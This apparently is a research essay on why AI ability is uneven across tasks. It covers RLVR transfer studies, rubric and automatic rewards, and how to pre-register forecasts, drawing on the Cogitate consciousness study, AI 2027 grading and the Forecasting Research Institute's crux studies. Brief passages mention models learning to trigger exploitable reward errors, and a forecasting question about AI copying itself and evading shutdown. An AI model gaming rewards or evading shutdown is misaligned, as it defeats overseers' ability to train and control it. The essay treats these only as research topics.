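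Other experiments changed one factor and kept the training data the same. Connecting a network's own totals to its forecast cut the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17. When Tsiokos supplied exact totals, the networks misread at most 2 boards if each possible total had its own input, but 10 to 317 if the total was given as an ordinary number. A single training step on the forecast reduced a perfect adder from 1,555 correct cases to between 5 and 518, unless Tsiokos shielded the adder from that step.

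These networks have only about 40,000 parameters, and each result comes from three training runs on one task. Still, they show that reliability can differ greatly even when data, effort and checkability are the same. A single matched pair of tasks could therefore show a gap for reasons that none of the explanations cover, so using many pairs is better.

### Whether training in one subject helps in others

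Several groups have used RLVR to train open language models in one subject and then tested them in others. These tests help decide between the narrow reading of the verifiability explanation, in which training improves little besides the tasks practised, and the wide reading, in which it improves other tasks too.

Studies disagree on whether training a model on mathematics improves its other abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training on mathematics alone also improved conversation and factual accuracy. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it slightly lowered scores outside mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that it improved puzzle solving but lowered the average score in programming. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained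 separate copies of a model on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The table gives scores in percent, or changes in percentage points.

| Study | Starting model | Training problems | Same subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | mathematics | four tests, 27.7 to 53.8 | four tests not focused on reasoning, 45.7 to 53.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 in mathematics | +3.1 | code, law, medicine and finance, −1.8 |
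| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | mathematics | +6.5 | the same subjects, +1.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 10,000 in mathematics | MATH500, 56.4 to 76.0 | puzzles, 9.1 to 24.1; code, 67.5 to 60.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5,000 in mathematics | MATH500, 40.6 to 66.3 | logic, 21.3 to 30.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 5,000 in logic | logic, 21.1 to 97.7 | MATH500, 36.4 to 60.6 |

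Differences between the starting models may explain part of the conflict. Huan and colleagues used a raw model that had not yet learned to follow instructions well, and 60% of its improvement outside reasoning came from one test, CoQA, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The low starting score may mean that the raw model often didn't answer in the expected form. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues used had already been trained on the output of a strong reasoning model, so it probably had fewer easy gains left.

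The drop in programming is also less clear than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged two tests. Scores rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. They also found that a model can do much worse when a test's format differs from the format it was trained on, which could affect two tests of the same skill differently.

The studies agree more about which subjects are easy to improve. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on any of the four subjects raised MATH500 scores by 18 to 26 points. Logic scores rose by 77 points after training on logic, but by only 4 to 13 points after training on any of the other three. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 3,000 examples from each of six subjects. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training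 in other subjects, while logic, reading tables and predicting what a program does needed training on those tasks themselves. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, even though the model stayed poor at the games.

Yang's and Cheng's groups both suspect that models improve so readily at mathematics because they saw so much of it in their original training. They can't check this, since the makers of the Qwen models haven't published that data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, in which the same sum can appear in a story about a zoo or a school. They varied how common one kind of story was in the original training, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning,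 half of it on that kind of story. The reinforcement learning didn't help with that kind of story when it had made up 0% or 0.1% of the original data, but at 1% it helped even on the hardest problems.

This directly tests how two predictors combine. The check was equally good in every run but useless without a little data, which favours multiplying the factors in Karpathy's formula over adding them.

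Contamination is another reason for caution about the Qwen results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's mathematics scores rise even with rewards unrelated to correct answers, mainly because the model had memorised benchmark problems. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards helped consistently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in the Llama and OLMo models it tested. MATH500 is one of the affected benchmarks, so some of the apparent transfer to mathematics may be recall.

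Nearly all the tests in these experiments, including those in law and medicine, have answer keys. They measure how well skill carries over from one checkable subject to another, not how well it carries over to work that no program can grade.

### Rewards without an automatic check

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions without relying on a program to recognise a good answer. A language model wrote a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer, and another model acted as judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion separately:

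reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all criteria

RLVR is the special case in which the checklist has a single item that a program can check. In the most successful version, the judge read the checklist and gave one overall rating. Qwen2.5-7B trained on these ratings scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by doctors, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no checklist. Training with a judge that had a reference answer but no checklist gave a score of 31.7%, so much of the improvement may be due to the reference answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both the training and the main tests, so the model may also have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

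Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, directly compared training on automatic checks with training on a judge's scores. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 5,000 mathematics problems in the same order. A program rewarded one copy for correct final answers, and a reward model scored the other. The reward model had been trained on people's preferences and had no access to the answer key. They also trained a third copy on 5,000 chat requests, using the same reward model. The last column is the percentage of open-ended requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to a standard one.

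| Training | MATH500 | AIME, 2024 to 2026 | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |

These results seem to count against the verifiability explanation. Removing the automatic check lowered the MATH500 score by one point, which is well within chance for 500 problems. Chat training with no answer key raised the score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for training on checked mathematics. But if almost any reward raises Qwen's MATH500 score, we can't use that test to tell which reward is better. AIME is more informative because its 2026 contest took place after the model's release, and training with the automatic check did slightly better there. As Yin and colleagues note, a good reward model may also have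 learned to recognise correct reasoning, in which case it is itself an imperfect check.

The last column fits the explanation better, because training on checkable work improved responses to open-ended requests, but much less than chat training did. Checked mathematics raised the score by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9 points gained from chat training. A model trained on 46 times as many checked examples, from many subjects, still won only 30.3% of the comparisons on these requests.

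If rubrics and judges count as checks, as Karpathy's argument implies, the verifiability explanation fits any success, because whatever AI learns must have had some usable reward. To keep the explanation testable, forecasters have to say in advance what counts as a check. For example, they could count only programs that contain no language model.

The experiments also need to distinguish between the kinds of errors a judge makes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random errors in the reward mostly slow learning. Errors that a model can learn to trigger, such as high scores for answers that open with a certain phrase, can stop learning or make the model collapse, even if they are rare at first. Wei's condition of low noise is therefore incomplete, because a judge that is often wrong at random may train a model better than one that is rarely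 wrong but easy to fool. The best reward may also be a mixture, since the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which automatic checks and rubrics together beat either alone.

### Small models and frontier models

Most of these models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and a typical training run is short. Each run by Yin and colleagues took about three hours on one machine. Frontier models are much larger and have been trained on many subjects for far longer, so they may respond differently.

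Some evidence supports this objection. Cheng and colleagues gave models many attempts at AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts each, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one, which suggests that training had mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already find. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original version however many attempts both had. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the trained subject widened during training and then levelled off, so very short experiments may exaggerate transfer.

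Researchers can still test the direction of an effect at several model sizes, and the main results have held so far. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues found that chat training beat training on checked mathematics on open-ended requests, by 31 points at 4 billion parameters and 28 at 8 billion.

Suppose an effect is 12 points at 1 billion parameters, 10 at 7 billion and 8 at 32 billion. If it keeps shrinking at the same rate per tenfold increase in size, it will be about 4 points at 1 trillion. A forecaster could be fairly confident that the effect still exists at that size, but not that it is exactly 4 points. If it had fallen from 12 to 2 over the same range, even its direction in a frontier model would be in doubt.

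### Two runs that differ only in the reward

A larger version of the comparison by Yin and colleagues would be a good test for 2028. It should start from a model whose training data is public, so that researchers can remove any problem the model has already seen. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports doing this for its reinforcement learning experiments. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement does not depend on the quality of the reward. The problems must also appear in the same order in all runs. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 41% in science, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25%.

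A judge uses more computing power to grade attempts than a simple automatic check does, so "equal computing power" needs a definition. The question below equalises the computing power used to make attempts and learn from them, and excludes grading. It therefore tests whether a model learns more per attempt from an automatic check than from a judge. Including grading would give the automatic check an extra advantage.

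On a test of 1,000 problems, if the checked run solves 125 that the judged run misses, and the judged run solves 75 that the checked run misses, the 5-point difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 3 points. Scores also vary by chance between repeated runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin is nearly 4 points with three runs of each kind.

The experiment would be affordable. Yin and colleagues used at most 27 GPU-hours per run. A model eight times as large, trained on four times as many problems, would need roughly 860 GPU-hours per run, which would cost about $2,600 at an assumed $3 an hour. Nine runs would cost around $23,000, though longer answers and a search for good settings could multiply the total several times.

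The probability of a yes might be 0.75 under the verifiability explanation. It might be 0.3 under the data explanation, the effort explanation and the common-curve view, since both runs have the same problems and nearly the same spending. A yes would then favour verifiability over each of the other three by a factor of 2.5, and a no would favour each of them over verifiability by a factor of 2.8. Neither answer would help distinguish those three from one another. A no would also leave open whether checks matter indirectly, by attracting investment.

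> By 31 December 2028, will an open experiment show that a language model scores at least 5 percentage points higher after training with automatic checks than after equal training without them? A qualifying experiment must train copies of one model that has at least 30 billion parameters and public training data, using at least 20,000 problems in mathematics, programming or logic that are not in that data. Every copy gets the same problems in the same order, the same number of attempts, and the same computing power for making attempts and learning from them. In the checked runs, a program that contains no language model compares each answer with a key or runs it against tests. In the unchecked runs, a judge built from the same starting model rates each answer without a key, tests or tools. The judge may learn only from people's ratings of answers to other problems. In the control runs, rewards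 are random. There must be at least three runs of each kind, and the final version of every copy must be tested on at least 1,000 new problems of the same kinds. The starting model must score between 10% and 50% on these problems. Either the checked or the unchecked runs must improve on that score by at least 10 points on average, and the control runs must improve by less than half as much as the better of the two. The answer is yes if the checked runs score at least 5 points higher on average than the unchecked runs, and no otherwise. If several experiments qualify, the latest one published by 31 December 2028 decides. If none qualifies, the same threshold applies to the latest open experiment published in 2027 or 2028 that trains copies of a model with at least 7 billion parameters on the same problems, varies only whether the reward comes from an automatic check or from a judge without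 an answer key, and tests the copies on at least 500 problems. If there is no such experiment either, the question is void.

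## Recording predictions in advance: a test of consciousness theories and the grading of AI 2027

Even a clean experiment settles little if each side decides what it predicted after seeing the result. Research on consciousness has long had this problem. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a survey of more than 400 published experiments, which found that an experiment's design was largely enough to predict which theory it would support. The usual remedy is pre-registration: publishing predictions and methods before anyone knows the results. A contest between two theories of consciousness put pre-registration to a demanding test. The AI scenario *AI 2027* did the same for a looser form, in which dated forecasts are published and graded later.

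### The Cogitate collaboration

In 2018, supporters of two rival theories began to design joint experiments with researchers who favoured neither. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had coined the term "adversarial collaboration" for such projects. This one, called Cogitate, compared two accounts of how the brain produces conscious experience:

- Global neuronal workspace theory, whose chief architect is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The broadcast starts with a burst of activity called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is essential to it.
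- Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself. Its supporters think this network lies mainly at the back of the brain.

In the experiment, 256 participants looked at clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond only to a few target pictures, so the researchers could separate brain activity due to seeing from activity due to the task. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants (fMRI) and magnetic fields in 102 (MEG), and recorded from electrodes already implanted in the brains of 34 epilepsy patients.

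*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), published while data collection was under way, sorts the possible results in advance. Some would support a theory, some would count as failures, and others would be less conclusive failures, which might come from the limits of the methods. The theorists endorsed the predictions, but neutral laboratories collected the data. For fMRI and MEG, the researchers used a third of the data to refine their analysis, then fixed the methods and applied them to the rest.

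Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results:

| Test | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a computer can read what a person sees | the front as well as the back | best at the back | type of picture at both; orientation reliably only at the back |
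| Activity while a picture stays on screen | a burst at the front when it appears and another when it vanishes | steady activity at the back throughout | first burst only; some steady activity at the back, but none for orientation |
| Which areas synchronise | visual areas with the front, briefly | visual areas with one another, throughout | no support for either on the registered measure |

Each theory clearly failed a prediction. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the two bursts that workspace theory predicted. The analysis was probably sensitive enough to detect this pattern, because it did so in 10 electrodes elsewhere. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find. The electrode results fit workspace theory on a second measure of connectivity, but the researchers labelled that measure exploratory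 because they had not registered it in advance.

### How the two camps responded

Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When a result is inconvenient, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it.

When the team announced its first results in June 2023, Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, said they confirmed the theory's claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. She thought "sampling limitations" might explain the missing synchrony. That is plausible for the electrode recordings, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. But MEG covers the whole brain, and the synchrony in the MEG recordings was brief too.

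Dehaene was pleased with the first burst, which occurred even for pictures irrelevant to the task. He suspected that the second was missing because people's minds had wandered, so their experience no longer followed the picture. The protocol, which he co-authored, assumes that participants would experience each picture for as long as it was on screen. But it also makes the second burst conditional on their consciously noticing the picture vanish, and in one place calls that burst only a possibility. His explanation therefore has some basis in the protocol, and more precise wording would have prevented the argument.

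He also complained that integrated information theory had faced easier tests, because none of them examined its mathematical core. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they didn't test the core of either theory. They tested claims about where in the brain each core operates, and supporters could change those claims and keep the rest of the theory.

Neither camp gave up its theory. Dehaene's 2026 lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, still presents ignition as a key prediction, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice. Registering the predictions did make it much harder to claim afterwards that global workspace theory had never needed a second burst. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet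 on Consciousness* (2025), Kahneman thought such projects worthwhile even if the adversaries don't change their minds, because everyone else might.

### What to blame for a failed prediction

Dehaene's prediction depended on more than his theory. It also required that people kept attending to the picture, that the electrodes were in the right places, and that the analysis could detect a burst. In general,

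theory + supporting assumptions → prediction

If the prediction fails, something on the left is false, but logic alone doesn't show what. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos's partial answer was to judge a theory by whether it keeps producing testable predictions. By that standard, blaming the failure on wandering minds is acceptable if it leads to a new test. For example, if wandering minds were the cause, the second burst should appear when participants have to press a button as the picture vanishes, although this would bring back the reporting task the designers wanted to avoid.

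Explanations of uneven AI ability depend on supporting assumptions too, and each has an excuse ready:

| Explanation | Awkward result | Likely excuse | What to record beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | AI stays poor at a checkable task | "That task was less checkable than we thought" or "The laboratories did not try" | the check's measured error rate; what counts as a serious attempt |
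| Data | AI does well with few public examples | "The companies had private examples" | companies' statements about their data |
| Effort | AI does well at a neglected task | "Somebody worked on it in secret" | signs of effort, such as purchases and hiring |
| Tacit knowledge | AI learns an unwritten skill | "It was written down after all" | practitioners' search for manuals and records |
| Simulation gap | AI does well in the real job | "The practice was more realistic than we thought" | a comparison of the practice tasks with the job |
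| Common curve | a gap persists | "The lag is longer than we thought" | the date by which the gap should close |

Some of these excuses will be true. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, for instance, were a worse check than they seemed. "The laboratories did not try" may also be true, but a supporter of the verifiability explanation who often relies on this excuse is conceding that effort decides the outcome.

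Narrower definitions can create new excuses for failed predictions. Redwood Research has one label for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, and another for those that also don't need new ideas. The distinction is sensible, but unless somebody sorts the tasks before the test, a forecaster can blame any failure on a need for new ideas.

How much a failure should count against an explanation depends on how sure its supporter was of the assumptions. Suppose a forecaster gives the verifiability explanation a probability of 50%, and is 90% sure that a set of tasks is as checkable as it looks. If both are true, AI will certainly do well on the tasks. If either is false, it will do badly 80% of the time. The forecaster's probabilities work out as follows:

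chance that AI does badly = (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.44

chance that it does badly and the explanation is true = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04

After a bad result, the explanation's probability falls from 50% to 9% (0.04 / 0.44). If the forecaster had been only 60% sure about the tasks, the probability would fall to 29%. A forecaster who was confident before the test can therefore protect the explanation by later recalling doubts they didn't have, so a registration should include the probability they assign to each assumption.

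### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then AI research during 2027, and includes many dated forecasts. In *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the LessWrong user wingspan (2025) examined the two numerical forecasts for mid-2025. The scenario forecast top scores of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The actual top scores in July were about 45% and 75%.

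Even these precise numbers left room for argument. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, replied that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, and admitted that he had never made this clear. The scenario also didn't specify whether a model could make several attempts in parallel and submit the best one, or which score it took as the starting point. These choices greatly affect how much of the predicted rise took place:

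| Scores counted | At publication | Best by the end of August 2025 | Share of the rise to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' later figures | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| One attempt | 62.4% | 74.5% | 54% |
| Best of several parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo published their own grades in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Their method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then stretch or compress the rest of the forecast to fit. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted.

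The grading of AI 2027 put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-benchVerified was surprisingly slow. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its $500 billion valuation came in October instead of June. Most of the qualitative predictions were judged to be on pace, such as the prediction that companies would find uses for agents despite their unreliability. At 65% of the original speed, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff taken into account, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

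Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged weaknesses in their grades, several of which would matter in any registration of predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 equally gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they consider computing power less central. Their reason is good, but it would be more convincing if they had recorded the weights in April 2025.

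An error in AI 2027's published graph also left two possible grades for METR's time horizon. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published trajectory, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from AI 2027's model. The size of the largest training run could not be properly graded because companies don't disclose it.

The most instructive grade is for how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors marked it as behind schedule, mainly because they now think they overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. A METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. One of the authors argued in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that the grade was arguably too harsh, since the speed-up had grown a good deal during the year from a lower base. That may well be right, but it is also an example of blaming a supporting assumption.

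Outsiders judged the same forecasts differently. In July, wingspan suggested that everything might take about twice as long as in the scenario. That autumn, the LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* described the mid-2025 predictions as "substantially vindicated" and only a month late.

### Why the right pace is not the right explanation

The grades are useful for judging when things will happen. They are little help in explaining why AI is better at some tasks than others, because every explanation is compatible with progress at 65% of the predicted speed. The low score on SWE-bench Verified can't separate the explanations either, since all of them imply that AI will be good at programming, and faulty problems had limited the scores.

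Surveyed forecasters made a similar mistake, expecting 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 when the result was about 81%. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, where they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Both tests are checkable, so checkability can't explain the difference.

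Grading forecasts of pace can even favor the wrong explanation. Suppose one forecaster, who thinks checkability matters, predicts scores of 80% on checkable tasks and 50% on judgment-heavy ones. Another, who expects no gap, predicts 60% on both. The actual scores are 60% and 30%. The second forecaster has the smaller average error, 15 points against 20, even though the first predicted the 30-point gap exactly. A test of explanations should therefore score predictions about gaps separately from predictions about pace.

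In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that science would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023. The bet was clearly settled, but the outcome favoured neither workspace theory nor integrated information theory.

### What a registration must contain

1. Ratings signed by a holder, someone who actually believes the explanation. Before any model attempts the tasks, the holder rates each one on the relevant predictor, such as checkability. If a critic does the rating, supporters can say that the test was of a caricature. The holder also has to choose between a narrow and a wide reading of the explanation.
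2. A probability for each outcome, and for each supporting assumption. Cogitate had pass marks but no probabilities, so nobody can tell how much confidence Dehaene had placed in the second burst.
3. The analysis, including the scale, the weights and the computer code. Researchers can refine it on some of the tasks and then fix it before scoring the others. They can still try other methods afterwards if they label the results exploratory, as the Cogitate team did.
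4. The permitted excuses, with the evidence that each requires. An accepted excuse should remove the question from the holder's score even if the holder's prediction came true. Otherwise, holders will use excuses only to erase their failures.
5. A judge whom the rival holders accept. The judge should rule on excuses before seeing the scores. Neutral organisers can also help the two sides to agree on questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its adversarial collaboration on AI risk.
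6. A scoring rule, so that nobody can choose a flattering one later.

A forecast can gain some of these protections after it is published. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

### Scoring the holders

The Brier score is a common scoring rule for probabilities. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability of a yes and the outcome, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and square it. Then average over the questions:

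Brier score = sum of (probability − outcome)² / number of questions

A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1. If the answers to the questions on invented programming languages, software patches and research tasks turn out to be yes, no and no, we can score the illustrative probabilities for the effort explanation and the common-curve view in the same way.

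| Question | Answer | Effort, chance of yes | Squared error | Common curve, chance of yes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented languages | yes | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.15 | 0.723 |
| Patches | no | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Research tasks | no | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Brier score | | | 0.134 | | 0.262 |

The holder of the common-curve view was closer on two of the three questions but scored worse overall because of a confident wrong answer about the languages. With only three questions, one surprise can decide the ranking. The likelihood ratios also favour the effort view, by a combined factor of about 2.6 if the answers are independent (0.50/0.15 × 0.75/0.80 × 0.70/0.85).

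The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. If a holder believes that a yes has probability p but states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The expected score is lowest when the stated probability q equals the believed probability p. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and states 0.6 can expect a score of 0.24. Stating 0.9 instead would raise the expected score to 0.33.

The score belongs to the holder, though, and a good explanation may have a holder who is bad at turning it into probabilities. It is therefore better to recruit several holders for each explanation and score the average of their forecasts. A complete registration for one of them, on the question about research tasks, might read:

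> The holder believes that practice on checkable research tasks carries over only partly to judgment-heavy ones. Without seeing any AI results, the holder has rated all 300 tasks from 1 (no reliable check) to 5 (a fast and accurate automatic check). The ratings average 4.7 for the checkable tasks and 1.8 for the judgment-heavy ones. The holder gives a probability of 0.60 to a yes, 0.90 to the assumption that the ratings are about right, and 0.80 to the assumption that no leading company will have trained a model on experts' grades of research plans. The analysis uses the attached code and the success rates and 15-point threshold in the question. Any other comparison is exploratory. Either of two excuses removes the question from the holder's score, whatever the answer. The first is that agreement between the experts on the judgment-heavy tasks (kappa) exceeds 0.8, which would mean that these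 tasks are easier to check than the holder thought. The second is that a leading company stated before the results that it had trained a model on experts' grades of research plans. Three researchers with no ties to AI companies, accepted by holders of at least two rival explanations, rule on the excuses before they see the models' scores. The holder signs this registration before any model attempts the tasks and later receives a Brier score.

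## Choosing which questions to ask: the Forecasting Research Institute's studies and a worked set

Testing AI on invented languages or blind-reviewed patches takes months of paid work, so a forecaster needs to know which questions are worth asking before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on this problem in two studies about the danger that AI will destroy humanity. Why AI is uneven is a different dispute, but the studies' way of measuring a question's value can be adapted to it.

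### A search for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment with 22 people in April and May 2023. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The other eleven were worried, and most of them worked on AI safety or knew the subject well.

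For eight weeks they argued online and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other side's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments accounted for little of even this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk.

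The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. From about 250 ideas, the researchers developed 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each. Four questions received more careful treatment, at about an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of a yes answer and the probability of a catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated the probability of a catastrophe after a no from the participants' other estimates.

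The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The study illustrates it with one pair of participants:

| | Sceptic's estimate of catastrophe | Worried participant's estimate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
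| After a no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging the pair's odds puts the probability of a yes at 22%, so the expected gap after the question resolves is about 21.7 points (0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2). The best question would therefore narrow the gap by one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. A yes would widen the gap, so the question helps only because a no is more likely and would reassure the worried participant.

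Most questions about what AI can do would only slightly reduce participants' uncertainty about the catastrophe. A question about AI's coding ability would remove 0.48% of that uncertainty for the median worried participant and none for the median sceptic. For a question about solving novel mathematical problems, the figures were 0.29% and zero. A question about whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten apps by itself would remove none for the median member of either group.

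Capability questions can still be informative in other disputes, because a question's usefulness depends on what the sides disagree about. Both groups already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and their disagreement was not about coding ability. Similarly, another record on a mathematics benchmark would not help distinguish between the explanations of uneven ability.

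Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from a change among superforecasters, and the worried group from a change among AI alignment researchers. Such changes are informative because people one trusts usually have a reason for changing their minds, but a question about them doesn't help someone design an experiment, because it doesn't identify the reason. "Will most AI researchers accept the data explanation by 2028?" would have the same defect.

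### How the studies computed value of information

Value of information is the average amount by which an answer would change somebody's estimate. Suppose the current probability of the catastrophe is p and the probability after an answer is q. The studies measure the size of the change with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

change = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

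The value of the question weights the two possible changes by their probabilities:

value of information = P(yes) × change after a yes + P(no) × change after a no

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a forecaster gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and some other event a 35% chance. The forecaster would raise the catastrophe estimate to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. These changes amount to 0.026 and 0.009 bits, so the question is worth their weighted average, 0.015 bits (0.35 × 0.026 + 0.65 × 0.009). Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.72 bits. The question provides 2.1% of that maximum, about as much as the worried group's better questions.

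A question about an alarming event can have little value if the event is unlikely. Two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first, would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question had about 0.01% of the maximum value for them.

### Twenty-four interviews and 75 questions

The other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), used interviews to find better questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They typically asked for an event by 2030 that was at least 10% likely and would greatly raise the person's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. They then asked for another event by a later date, assuming the first had happened, and so on. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which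 each branch shows how the estimate would change.

Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. They didn't have to write precise rules for resolving questions, since experts rarely have practice doing that. A separate team turned their ideas into 75 questions, sometimes dropping a condition to make the outcome less predictable.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers chose a smaller set of questions, mainly those with high scores, for forecasts that took about 20 minutes each. They compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

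The ratio is large, but both values are small. The interview questions averaged 1.2% of the maximum, which implies about 0.13% for the popular platform questions. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because the same eight people helped to select them and later rated them. The researchers chose the platform questions for popularity, and they acknowledge that platforms don't try to maximise this kind of value and that people may like a question for other reasons.

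### What eight people's ratings can support

The highest-rated question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or other parts of ordinary life. Its rating averaged 3.55% of the maximum, mostly because of one forecaster. This person thought the event 0.5% likely but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which makes the question worth 25% of the maximum. Without that person's rating, the average would be about 0.5% of the maximum.

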